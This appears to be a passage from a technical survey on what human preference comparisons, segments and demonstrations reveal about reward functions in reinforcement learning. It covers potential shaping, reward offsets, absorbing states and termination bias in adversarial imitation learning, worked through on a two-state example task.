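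What comparisons reveal about start states depends on which pairs people see. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, both clips in a pair have the same start, goal and obstacles. If the two trajectories in each pair always share a start state, the answers give return differences only among trajectories from the same start. The derivation above then has a separate constant for each start state, and Φ can take any value at each of them. Like demonstrations, comparisons with shared starts therefore cannot rule out any potential shaping, but they still reveal the reward for each chance outcome.

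Text generation also has no chance outcomes. *TreeBoN* (2024) describes a language model as a policy whose state is the prompt plus the text so far, so the prompt is the start state. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, and the next state follows with certainty. For this setting, *From r to Q* (2024) proves that rewards that differ by potential shaping induce the same preferences. People's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt do not show whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

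### When both kinds of data leave the same rewards

Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories determine the reward up to the same equivalence class as recorded demonstrations from a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator if transitions are deterministic, the task has one start state, and the learner knows β. This follows from two theorems of Skalse and colleagues, who do not state it in this form.

Their theorem on recorded demonstrations shows that they determine the reward up to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and a mask of unreachable transitions. Their theorem on comparisons shows that these determine it up to k-initial shaping and the same mask. When each action has only one possible outcome, S′-redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions, which the mask already covers. When there is only one start state s₀, every potential shaping is k-initial, with k = Φ(s₀).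 If both conditions hold, demonstrations and comparisons both determine the reward up to potential shaping and the mask.

The two-state task meets these conditions. For β = 1, the table shows how often the demonstrator finishes and how often a person comparing two recordings prefers the one that finishes at once.

| Reward (x, y) | Demonstrator finishes | Preferred to staying once | Preferred to staying twice | Exact return of finishing at once |
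|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.870 | 0 |
| (−1.5, −5) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.870 | −5 |
| (0, 10) | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.870 | 10 |
| (−3, 0) | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.997 | 0 |

Both kinds of data separate the last reward from the others, and neither separates the first three.

The demonstrations and the comparisons agree because a learner can compute either from the other. In a deterministic task, the optimal advantage of an action is R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V(s) is the best return available from s. This is the reward after shaping with Φ = V. The discounted sum of advantages along a trajectory is therefore G(ξ) − V(s₀), so a learner who has recovered the advantages from demonstrations can sum them to predict every comparison. For example, staying twice lowers the return by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which is the gap found from the comparisons. Conversely, comparing the best trajectories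 that begin with each of two actions gives the difference between those actions' advantages.

The equality assumes unlimited data. With finite data, comparisons of whole trajectories provide less information about late decisions, because discounting shrinks the effect of those decisions on the return. After 50 stays, the demonstrator still finishes with probability 0.731. But the returns from finishing then and from staying once more differ by only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so a person comparing the two trajectories prefers the better one with probability 0.501.

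Skalse and colleagues remark in an appendix that if the reward depends only on the state and the action, Boltzmann policies and Boltzmann comparisons of trajectories leave the same ambiguity about the reward. This restriction isn't enough by itself, because the value of a chance outcome can come from later rewards. Suppose the gamble pays nothing when the agent takes it but leads, with equal probability, to a state whose only action pays 10 or to a state whose only action pays −10. Each reward now depends only on the state and the action. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator still chooses between gambling and declining as if both later actions paid 0. The learner can infer from comparisons that the two outcomes have returns of 9 and −9, so it still learns more from them than from demonstrations. This difference would disappear if transitions were deterministic.

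### Why the choice of policy is unaffected

A policy's expected return is the average return of the trajectories it produces, so a change of reward that lowers every trajectory's return by k also lowers every policy's expected return by k. A mask of unreachable transitions doesn't change any policy's expected return. All the rewards that fit the comparisons therefore rank all policies in the same order, with the same gaps between them, and have the same optimal policies. For example, a policy that stays with probability one half at each step has an expected return of −0.91 under (−1, 0) and −5.91 under (−1.5, −5). In both cases, this is 0.91 less than the return from finishing at once.

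The larger class of rewards consistent with noisy demonstrations is just as harmless for this purpose. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average of Φ over the start states, and S′-redistribution doesn't change expected returns. Given unlimited data, the extra information in comparisons therefore doesn't help someone who only wants the best policy for the environment the data came from.

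Lazzati and Metelli measure how much the ambiguity matters for a given use. They find the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data, and call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data. For choosing a policy in the two-state task, the uninformativeness of the comparisons is zero, since finishing at once is optimal under every reward on the line. For predicting the exact return of finishing at once, the uninformativeness is unbounded unless the learner assumes a limit on the size of the rewards. If all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the return could be anything in that range, so the best guess is 0 and the worst-case error is 10.

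Drago and colleagues study a person who has several objectives, such as speed and safety in driving, and who may also answer that two trajectories are equally good or cannot be ranked. In their model, if rewards are built from known features and the set of pairs is rich enough, the answers determine the sum of the objectives for every trajectory, so the learner can find a policy that is optimal for the sum. The answers reveal less about the individual objectives. If there are two objectives, the learner cannot tell which is which or how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers.

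As with optimal demonstrations, the guarantee for the choice of policy no longer holds if the discount factor changes. The reward (2, 30) fits all the comparisons in the two-state task at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.95 its optimal policy is to stay forever.

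## What do comparisons of segments fix?

Whole trajectories can be long, so experimenters often show people short clips, called segments, as Christiano and colleagues did. Segments can reveal more than whole trajectories because of where they end. Shaping changes a whole trajectory's return only through its start state, but it changes a segment's return through its final state too. Most kinds of shaping therefore change how a person compares segments that end in different states.

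How much comparisons of segments reveal about the reward depends on whether the two segments in a pair can differ in length. Skalse and colleagues allow different lengths and prove that Boltzmann comparisons then determine the reward of every possible transition exactly. Knox and colleagues pair segments of equal length and prove that comparisons by return can then fail to determine even which policy is optimal.

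### Comparing a step with nothing

The proof by Skalse and colleagues uses a segment with no steps at all. It consists of a single state s and has a return of 0. Suppose a person compares it with a single step from s to s′ and prefers the step with probability p. The Boltzmann formula then gives

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) ln[p/(1 − p)].

The learner can test every possible transition in this way, so only the rewards of impossible transitions remain free.

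In the two-state task with β = 1, a person prefers staying once over nothing with probability 0.269, and finishing over nothing with probability 0.5. The log-odds are −1 and 0, which are the values of x and y. Comparisons of whole trajectories could not distinguish the reward (−1, 0) from (0, 10), but under (0, 10) these probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.99995.

Comparisons of segments also show at which step the agent earns a reward. In the earlier example with a middle state M, shaping added 9 to the step into M and subtracted 10 from the step out of it, which left every trajectory's return unchanged. A person who compared either step with nothing would answer differently after the change. The same goes for the unreachable walk from B to A, if an experimenter uses a simulator to place the agent in B and records the walk.

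The empty segment is convenient but not essential. If a person compares an n-step segment with the same segment extended by one step, the returns differ by γⁿ times the reward for the extra step. For example, staying twice instead of once adds 0.9x to the return. If x = −1, the person prefers the shorter segment with probability 0.711, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.9, and x can be calculated from these log-odds. Comparing one finish with one stay then gives y − x = 1, so y = 0.

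Pairs of segments can also share a start state without losing information, if their lengths differ. With whole trajectories, we couldn't tell from pairs with a shared start how much more one start state was worth than another. But the empty segment in s and a step out of s both start in s, and comparing them is enough to find the reward for that step.

Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies on very flexible comparisons, the exact form of the Boltzmann noise and unlimited data. It also assumes that people score a segment only by the reward inside it. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, question this assumption, arguing that someone who cares only about winning at chess would judge part of a game by how it is likely to continue from the last position shown. For such a person, an empty segment showing a promising position is worth more than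 0, and the formula above would give the wrong reward.

### Why equal lengths hide a constant

Suppose both segments in a pair have n steps, and we add a constant c to the reward of every step. This adds cn to each segment's return without discounting, or c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) with discounting. Either way, both returns change by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same, and so do the person's answers.

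In the two-state task, adding 2 to both rewards turns (−1, 0) into (1, 2). A person still prefers one finish to one stay with probability 0.731. But d falls from 1 to −0.8, so the agent should now stay forever. This is why Knox and colleagues conclude that comparisons by return cannot always identify the optimal policies when episodes can have different lengths.

The two papers also differ in what they try to identify, but this doesn't explain their opposite conclusions. Skalse and colleagues try to identify the reward itself, and their comparisons do so. When γ is known, this is a stricter requirement than identifying the set of optimal policies. Noise doesn't explain the opposite conclusions either, because the constant cancels with or without it.

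A single pair of segments of unequal length is enough to reveal the constant here, if people compare them often enough for the learner to measure the probability of each answer. A person prefers staying once to staying twice with probability 0.711 under (−1, 0) and 0.289 under (1, 2). People may find such a question harder to answer, since they have to judge whether an extra second of some behaviour is better than none. The question is clearer when rewards have a familiar unit. Knox and colleagues described the rewards in their delivery task to participants as dollar amounts, although they too compared only segments of equal length.

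### What else equal lengths leave open

Adding a constant to the reward at every step never changes a comparison between segments of equal length, but other changes to the reward might not affect these comparisons either. Skalse and colleagues leave restrictions on segment length, such as a minimum or maximum, to future work. For equal lengths, a short calculation shows which changes have no effect, though this result is not a published theorem.

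Let D(x) be the difference R₁(x) − R₂(x) between two rewards on a transition x. The two rewards produce the same Boltzmann comparisons exactly when all n-step segments have the same difference in return, K. Now take any n + 1 consecutive transitions x₀, x₁, …, xₙ. They contain two n-step segments, one starting a step later than the other, so

D(x₀) + γD(x₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ₋₁) = K,

D(x₁) + γD(x₂) + … + γⁿ⁻¹D(xₙ) = K.

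Multiplying the lower equation by γ and subtracting it from the upper one cancels everything in the middle:

D(x₀) − γⁿD(xₙ) = (1−γ)K.

Suppose the task never ends and γ is below 1. If D were constant, its value would have to be c = (1−γ)K/(1−γⁿ). Subtracting c from D on both sides gives

D(x₀) − c = γⁿ[D(xₙ) − c].

So the deviation from c at any transition is γⁿ times the deviation n steps later. The largest deviation in size is then γⁿ times another that is no larger, which is possible only if both are zero. D therefore equals c on every possible transition.

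In a task that never ends, comparisons between segments of equal length determine the reward up to one constant and a mask of impossible transitions. This holds for any segment length, including a single step.

In a task without terminal states, adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the choice of policy. Skalse and colleagues note in an appendix that shaping with Φ = k in every state of such a task adds (γ−1)k to every reward. A constant is therefore a special case of k-initial shaping, and equal-length segments never leave more of the reward undetermined than whole trajectories do. If the task has terminal states, Φ must be zero there, and adding a constant is no longer a form of shaping. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* likewise warns that constant shifts are harmless only if episode lengths are fixed or otherwise controlled.

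Marklund and Van Roy prove a related theorem for tasks that never end. In their model, people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards plus the value they expect from its final state onward. Any reward that explains such a person's preferences between segments also ranks infinite trajectories as the person would. In the proof, they construct a reward by subtracting the long-run average from the person's own reward, so it too differs from the original by a constant.

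The constant also explains when comparisons fail to determine rewards built from known features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which comparisons among p + 1 trajectories determine the weights of p features. Take a table with one row for each trajectory, containing its feature totals followed by a 1. The comparisons determine the weights if no column is a combination of the others.

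In the two-state task, let the features be the numbers of stays and finishes, and ignore discounting. Staying once, staying twice and finishing give the rows (1, 0, 1), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which meet the condition. But if every segment has n steps before the episode is over, the stays and finishes add up to n. The column of ones is then the sum of the other two columns divided by n, so the condition fails however many segments people compare.

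### Tasks without discounting

If γ = 1, the equation for the two overlapping segments reduces to D(x₀) = D(xₙ). The difference between the rewards must repeat every n steps, but it can vary in between.

Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, P and Q. If we add *a* to the reward for going from P to Q and subtract *a* from the reward for going back, the return of every two-step segment stays the same, because each segment contains one step in each direction. Comparisons of two-step segments therefore can't reveal *a*, however large it is. Comparisons of three-step segments can, because a segment that starts in P gains *a* and one that starts in Q loses *a*.

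Discounting also reveals the change, but only weakly if γ is close to 1. Suppose a = 1, β = 1 and the original rewards are zero. At γ = 0.9, a two-step segment from P returns 0.1 and one from Q returns −0.1, so people prefer the one from P with probability 0.55. It would take roughly 400 answers to distinguish this from an even split. At γ = 0.99, the probability falls to 0.505, and it would take roughly 40,000 answers.

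In this example the hidden change is potential shaping, with Φ(P) = 0 and Φ(Q) = a, so it does not affect which policy is optimal. It also cannot arise if the agent can always reach a state where it can stay. After any transition, the agent can go to such a state and repeat the action that keeps it there. Some repetition comes a multiple of n steps after the starting transition, so D must have the same value at both. Over a segment made only of repetitions, the returns differ by K, so D is K/n for the repeated action and hence for every transition.

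### Where a segment stops

The derivation for γ below 1 assumed that the agent could always take another step. If episodes end, the experimenter can either exclude segments that reach the end early or continue them in the absorbing state, where each step earns 0.

Suppose they exclude them and compare two-step segments in the two-state task. The agent can stay twice, for a return of 1.9x, or stay and then finish, for a return of x + 0.9y. The difference is 0.9(y − x), so the comparisons restrict the reward to the line y − x = 1. Whole trajectories restrict it to a different line, 0.1y − x = 1. Each kind of comparison separates rewards that the other cannot, so neither is less ambiguous. The lines cross only at (−1, 0), so both kinds of data together determine the reward exactly.

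In other tasks, excluding short segments can leave more than a constant undetermined. If every episode that starts in some state ends after one step, and the agent cannot enter that state from another, then no two-step segment contains that step, so its reward could be anything.

If segments instead continue past the end, the two-state task has a third two-step segment, in which the agent finishes and then spends a step in T, for a return of y. People prefer this segment to staying and then finishing with log-odds 0.1y − x = 1, and to staying twice with log-odds y − 1.9x = 1.9. The only solution to these equations is (x, y) = (−1, 0). A constant added to the rewards for staying and finishing no longer cancels, because it is added once in the new segment and twice in the others.

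Letting segments continue past the end is not always enough to determine the rewards. Suppose a task consists of a single path of three steps. It has three two-step segments, one starting at each non-terminal state, and the last includes a step in the absorbing state. Three segments have only two independent differences in return, which cannot determine three rewards.

Letting segments begin in the absorbing state solves this problem. A segment that spends all its steps there has return 0, so it plays the same role as the empty segment. The derivation above then applies to the whole task, including the absorbing state, so D must be the same constant everywhere. Both rewards are zero in the absorbing state, so that constant is zero and the rewards are identical. Without such segments, at most one number remains unknown, because the exact return of one segment would determine everything else.

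Segments that continue past the end also become less informative as they get longer, unless they can begin in the absorbing state. With 50-step segments in the two-state task, a comparison can separate the rewards (−1, 0) and (0, 10) only if one segment consists of staying at every step. The most informative segment to compare it with is staying 49 times and then finishing, which people prefer with probability 0.501 under the first reward and 0.514 under the second. Telling these probabilities apart would take roughly 6,000 answers, and more if the segments were longer.

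All of this depends on measuring how often people prefer each segment. Knox and colleagues show that noise-free comparisons of equal-length segments can fail to determine the optimal policies, even if segments continue past the end of the episode.

### The discount factor

We have assumed so far that the learner knows γ. Comparisons of one-step segments provide no information about γ, because the return of a single step is just its reward. Knox and colleagues count this as a separate reason that comparisons by return can fail to identify the optimal policies.

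The problem remains even if one-step comparisons determine the reward completely. Suppose the true reward in the two-state task is (1, 11), and the learner finds both numbers by having people compare each step with nothing. Finishing is best if γ is below 10/11 (about 0.909), and staying forever is best if γ is above that. Without knowing γ, the learner can't tell which the agent should do.

Longer segments can reveal γ, because a mistake made one step later lowers the return by γ times as much. In comparisons of whole trajectories under (−1, 0), the first unnecessary stay lowers the return by 1 and the next by 0.9. The ratio of the second loss to the first is γ, whatever the value of β. This works only if the comparisons include the same choice at different times. If people compare only staying twice with staying and then finishing, the learner obtains the product γ(y − x) = 0.9, which could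 mean that γ is 0.9 and the rewards differ by 1, or that γ is 1 and they differ by 0.9.

Knox and colleagues point out that, as of 2022, the best-known uses of human preferences to train language models relied on one-step segments. They say the data would have to come with a discount factor to remove the ambiguity, as Skalse and colleagues assume.

The discount factor has no effect if a conversation consists of one reply. It matters if someone uses the learned reward to train a model for conversations with several replies, where a good reply now might lead to worse ones later. One-step comparisons of replies to the same prompt also leave the reward partly undetermined, because adding the same number to the rewards of all replies to a prompt doesn't change the comparisons. This number can differ between prompts. It doesn't affect which reply is best when the conversation ends after one reply,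 but in a longer conversation the model's reply influences the next prompt, so these numbers could change which reply is best.

### Comparison designs side by side

The table assumes unlimited Boltzmann comparisons, a known β and a known γ below 1. Every design also leaves the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined. The last column gives the rewards that fit when the true reward in the two-state task is (−1, 0).

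| What people compare | What remains open | Two-state task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories from any start states | k-initial shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Line 0.1y − x = 1 |
| Whole trajectories, with a shared start in each pair | Any potential shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Line 0.1y − x = 1 |
| All segments, including empty ones | Nothing more | Only (−1, 0) |
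| Equal-length segments in a task that never ends | One constant added to every reward | Does not apply |
| Equal-length segments that stop when the episode ends | A constant added to every non-terminal reward, and more in some tasks | Line y − x = 1 |
| Equal-length segments that run past termination and may begin in the absorbing state | Nothing more | Only (−1, 0) |
| Equal-length segments that run past termination but begin elsewhere | At most one number | Only (−1, 0) with two or more steps |
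| One-step segments, with a shared non-terminal start in each pair | A separate constant for each state | Line y − x = 1 |

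## Why does a constant added to every reward matter when episodes can end?

Comparisons of equal-length segments that stop when the episode ends cannot reveal a reward offset, which is a constant c added to the reward of every non-terminal transition. In a task that never ends, the agent collects c on every step whatever it does, so the offset gives it no reason to change its behaviour. If episodes can end, the agent collects c only until the episode is over, so a positive offset rewards it for prolonging the episode and a negative one for ending it early.

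### Where an offset stops being shaping

In a task that never ends, an offset is a case of k-initial shaping, with the same potential in every state:

Φ = −c/(1−γ).

It raises the return of every trajectory by c/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, an offset of 2 raises every return by 20.

The equivalence fails at a terminal state, where Φ must be zero. For the offset of 2 that turned (−1, 0) into (1, 2) in the two-state task, the matching potential is Φ(A) = −20. Shaping with it adds −18 + 20 = 2 to the reward for staying, the same as the offset. But because Φ(T) = 0, shaping adds 20 to the reward for finishing, while the offset adds only 2. The difference of 18 is the discounted value of the 2s the agent would have collected if the episode had continued. In general, an offset of c affects the choice of policy like a one-time penalty of γc/(1−γ) for ending the episode.

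The table compares the offset with the shaping that it resembles. The probabilities assume β = 1.

| | Original (−1, 0) | Offset of 2: (1, 2) | Shaping with Φ(A) = −20: (1, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of finishing at once | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Return of staying once, then finishing | −1 | 2.8 | 19 |
| Return of staying forever | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| d | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |
| Person prefers one finish to one stay | 0.731 | 0.731 | nearly 1 |
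| Boltzmann-rational demonstrator finishes | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 0.731 |

Shaping raises all three returns by 20. The offset raises them by 2, 3.8 and 20, so the longest trajectory gains most and becomes the best. An agent trained on (1, 2) stays forever and gets a return of −10 under the true reward, the worst possible.

An offset of c lowers d by γc, so finishing remains optimal here as long as c is below d/γ, or about 1.11. Negative offsets cause the opposite error. If the true reward were (1, 2), the agent should stay forever for a return of 10. An offset of −2 would change the reward to (−1, 0), and the agent would finish at once for a true return of 2.

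Knox and colleagues call a task variable-horizon if episodes from the same state can have different lengths. This includes most tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails. If all episodes from a given state have the same length, an offset is harmless even though the episodes end. It is then shaping with a potential that depends on the number of steps left, m:

Φ = −c(1−γᵐ)/(1−γ).

This potential reaches zero exactly when the episode ends, as shaping requires. In a variable-horizon task, no such potential exists, because the number of steps left depends on what the agent does.

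### How a learner ends up with an offset

When the data don't determine the constant, it depends on the details of the learning algorithm. Suppose a learner keeps a table of rewards and fits it to comparisons of equal-length segments by plain gradient descent. Each update raises the rewards in one segment and lowers those in the other by the same total, so the sum of the table stays at its initial value.

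In the two-state task, the comparisons require y − x = 1. If the learner starts with both rewards at 0, it ends at (x, y) = (−0.5, 0.5), which makes finishing optimal. If it starts with both at 1, it ends at (0.5, 1.5), which makes staying forever optimal. Both results fit the same person's comparisons perfectly.

Knox and colleagues encountered this problem in small grid worlds. In an appendix to their 2022 paper, they report that learning from comparisons by return did "catastrophically poorly" when the segments contained no steps from after the end of an episode, with both simulated and human answers.

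### Showing people a step after the end

A step in the absorbing state can replace the empty segment, so that both segments in a pair have equal length. A person comparing "finish" with such a step picks each half the time under (−1, 0), but picks "finish" with probability 0.881 under (1, 2). About twenty answers would usually be enough to tell the two rewards apart.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, tested the effect of such steps in 30 randomly generated grid worlds. In each one, an agent moves between cells, receives a reward of −1 for every step, and ends the episode by reaching a goal or, in some worlds, a failure cell. Each segment had three steps, a random start state and random actions. In one condition, they discarded and redrew any segment in which the episode ended before the last step. In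 the other, they kept these segments and filled the remaining steps with transitions in the absorbing state.

Simulated people gave the answers, judging each segment by how far its actions fell short of optimal ones, but the learner modeled their answers as comparisons of return. It therefore learned an approximation of the optimal advantage, which it then used as a reward. The highest optimal advantage in any state is exactly zero, so offsets are easy to see. If the highest learned value in each state is well above or below zero, the learned function has an offset or some other error that can affect when the agent ends the episode.

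Absorbing steps moved these highest values closer to zero at every size of training set. The effect grew with the number of comparisons, but the values never reached zero everywhere. When the agent planned ahead using the learned function as its reward, it performed poorly without absorbing steps and much better with them. An agent that simply took the action with the highest learned value in each state did about equally well in both conditions. It never compares values across states or adds them up, so an offset can't affect its choices. (A figure caption in the paper attributes the significant improvement to this second agent, but this contradicts the main text and the appendix, and the caption has probably swapped the two.)

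### Loops that pay

Even with absorbing steps in the data, the two agents sometimes performed differently. Knox and colleagues traced the differences to loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state. Their argument assumes no discounting. If some loop has a positive learned return, an agent that maximises the learned reward can repeat it forever and increase its total without limit, so it will never end the episode. If every loop has a negative return, continuing forever lowers the total without limit, so the agent will end the episode if it can.

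In the two-state task, the only loop is "stay", and its return is x. Without discounting, the agent finishes if x is negative and stays forever if x is positive, however large y is. With discounting, the agent may finish even when x is positive. For example, at γ = 0.9, the reward (0.05, 1.05) gives d = 0.055, which is still positive, so the agent finishes.

If the best loop has a positive learned return, the agent that plans ahead with the learned function as its reward should do worse in tasks that it ought to end, and it may do better in tasks that it ought to continue. If the best loop has a negative return, the opposite should hold.

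The paper's preprint (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in 90 grid worlds, each at most five cells high and two wide. In 60 of them the best policy ends the episode, and in the other 30 it never does. In each world, the researchers ran every combination of three training-set sizes (10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons), two segment lengths (one and two steps) and two kinds of answers (noiseless and noisy), or 1,080 runs in total. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

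This is good evidence that loops explain the differences, but weaker evidence that they predict them, because the hypothesis came from analyzing 90 small grid worlds that appear to be the same ones used to test it. In the paper's summary table, the better agent in each case is also the opposite of the one supported by the reasoning beside it, which looks like a mistake. In 1,005 of the runs, the choice between the two agents made no difference.

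The failures can be severe. Knox and colleagues scale their results so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. They mention that on this scale, a policy that never ends the episode can score −1,000 or −10,000. They count all scores below −1 as −1 so that a few such policies don't dominate the average.

In the published paper, Knox and colleagues conclude that learning as if people judged by return is usually not disastrous once the data include absorbing steps, but that the learned reward still often has an arbitrary bias towards seeking or avoiding the end of the episode. They had not worked out what determines the return of the best loop, so a designer cannot predict which way the bias will go. The simulated people in these experiments did not judge by return, so the size of the remaining bias might differ for people who do.

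### What the remedies assume

Many researchers avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments because the end of an episode can give the agent information about what to do. If an episode ends when a robot falls over, for example, an agent with a positive reward on every step would learn to stay upright even if the learned reward did not depend on falling. In Atari games, they hid the ends of games and the loss of lives from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode. When a program made the comparisons in place of a person, they also replaced the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except Pong, and the agent had to learn this penalty from those comparisons.

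Knox and colleagues cite *imitation*, a 2022 software library by Gleave and colleagues, as another example of fixed episode lengths. They suggest the practice may have become common partly because learning from comparisons by return works badly without it. As of 2022, they knew of no one who had justified fixed lengths as a solution to the missing constant.

Fixing the episode length makes the offset irrelevant without revealing what it is. It can also change what the agent should do. Suppose "finish" in the two-state task returned the agent to A instead of ending the episode. The agent should then finish on every step whenever y is greater than x, which is true of both (−1, 0) and (1, 2). But in the original task, an agent with reward (1, 2) should never finish. A designer who trains in the continuous version and then uses the reward in the original still has to supply the missing constant.

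Other methods pick one reward from those that fit. Knox and colleagues list normalisation, which centres the rewards on a chosen value; a tanh output, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1; and L2 regularisation, which penalises large rewards. They object that the papers using these methods don't discuss what each choice assumes about the person's real preferences.

In the two-state task, all three methods make finishing optimal. If the clips contain equal numbers of stays and finishes, centring the rewards on zero gives (−0.5, 0.5), and so does a slight penalty on large rewards. Limiting both rewards to values between −1 and 1 leaves x between −1 and 0, where finishing is also optimal. Finishing is the right choice if the true reward is (−1, 0) but the wrong one if it is (1, 2), and the comparisons are the same in both cases. Normalisation did not cause this problem in Christiano and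 colleagues' experiments, because their episodes all had the same length.

If the designer is sure that people judge decisions by how close they are to optimal, the learner can make a more direct correction by subtracting the highest learned value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action is worth exactly zero. In 90 small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that this removed any difference between planning with the learned function and taking its best action. They don't recommend the correction, because it can change the optimal policy if people judge by return instead. In the two-state task, it would turn (1, 2) into (−1, 0).

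Adding absorbing steps lets people's answers determine the offset, but the offset then depends on how people value the time after an episode. Knox and colleagues point out that setting this value to zero adds knowledge about the task that the comparisons don't contain. People may not value that time at zero, for instance if finishing frees the agent to do something else useful.

Suppose the rewards within the task are 0.5 for staying and 0 for finishing, so the agent should stay. A person who values each step after the end at 1 would prefer one of those steps to either action. A learner that sets the value of those steps to 0 would infer rewards of −0.5 for staying and −1 for finishing, under which the agent should finish. Finishing is the right policy if the designer also wants the freed time to count, but not if the designer wants to judge the task on its own.

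Pairs of unequal length also reveal the offset, as the earlier example of staying once or twice showed, but only if people judge the total reward and not the average. Someone who judged by the average would rate one stay and two equally, whatever the reward for staying. The learner would then infer that x = 0 and, since y − x = 1, that the reward is (0, 1), which makes finishing optimal. It would infer this whether the true reward was (−1, 0) or (1, 2).

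*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review, describes route-choice models in which a traveller picks one road after another and the episode ends at an absorbing destination. It warns that road networks with cycles need care to avoid improper looping. It also recommends keeping the terminal condition explicit when adding neural networks, because a policy that predicts each turn well may still fail to reach the destination.

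### Ending an episode as evidence

Demonstrations contain evidence about the offset that equal-length comparisons lack, because the demonstrator decides whether to end the episode. If an optimal demonstrator finishes in the two-state task, the offset must be below 1.11. How often a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator finishes reveals more. With β = 1, the demonstrator finishes with probability 0.731 under (−1, 0) but only about once in 3,000 choices under (1, 2). The exact frequency determines d. An offset of c changes d by 0.9c, so once comparisons have fixed y − x, the frequency also determines c.

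The first table shows that equal-length comparisons easily reveal the shaping from (−1, 0) to (1, 20) but can't reveal the offset, while the opposite is true of demonstrations.

The evidence depends on the demonstrator being able to choose when to stop. If a recording stops because a time limit ran out, it doesn't show that the demonstrator wanted to stop. A learner that treats the time limit as a decision to stop would infer an offset that favours ending.

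### Termination bias in imitation learning

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found that adversarial imitation learning algorithms can also fail to use this evidence. These algorithms train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for steps with a higher D. The algorithms usually give the absorbing state a reward of zero without stating this assumption.

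The formula that turns D into a reward then builds in a preference for longer or shorter episodes. A common choice, −log(1−D), is never negative, so it encourages the agent to keep the episode going, while log D is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end early. A designer who picks the formula to suit the task has in effect supplied by hand part of what the agent was meant to learn.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the bias with three states: 1, 2 and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of both the expert's and the agent's steps, so D is 1/2. The step from 2 to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. The step from 2 back to 1 never occurs in the demonstrations, so D is 0.

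With −log(1−D), the paper's figures give a reward of about 0.3 for the first step, 0.477 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The agent therefore earns more by taking the detour than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the step back as one the expert never takes. The expert's path would return more only if the first step earned less than about 2% of what the step to the goal earns.

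Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a constant reward on its own in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping and the task rewards it for surviving. They replaced the trained discriminator with one that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's action in each state. A high score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned what the expert wanted.

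The same positive bias did harm in two tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People provided 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset and controller. With the reward −log(1−D) and no special treatment of the end of an episode, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy.

The reward log D − log(1−D) can be positive or negative, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's unskilled steps from the demonstrator's, so most rewards are negative and the agent learns to end the episode quickly.

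Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the absorbing state too. They add absorbing steps to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, and the discriminator scores them like any other step. If the expert often reaches the end and the agent seldom does, these steps earn a high reward. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations in the robot-arm tasks.

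In the two-state task, if each step in T earns z, finishing is best when 0.1y + 0.9z is greater than x. Adding c to all three rewards adds c to both sides, so the best action stays the same. When the constant also applies after the end, rewards continue forever, so the offset is again a form of shaping.

The method has drawbacks. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes that it turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires extra code around the environment to add the absorbing states. Kostrikov and colleagues tried calculating the total reward of the endless steps with a formula instead of simulating them, but found that training became much less stable.

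*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises a further difficulty with tasks that can end in several ways, only some of them successful. An agent that has learned that ending is good may still end the episode in the wrong way. In the paper's experiments, a version of the method needed more interaction with the environment than the original algorithm, because the agent also had to match how often the expert was in the absorbing state.

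*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair of tests that can expose a termination bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or it can end the episode early. Every step earns +1 in the first version and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased towards long episodes does well in the first version and badly in the second, and one biased towards short episodes does the reverse. Testing on only one version could make a bias that suits that version look like successful learning.

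## Do errors in people's answers hide the reward or reveal it?

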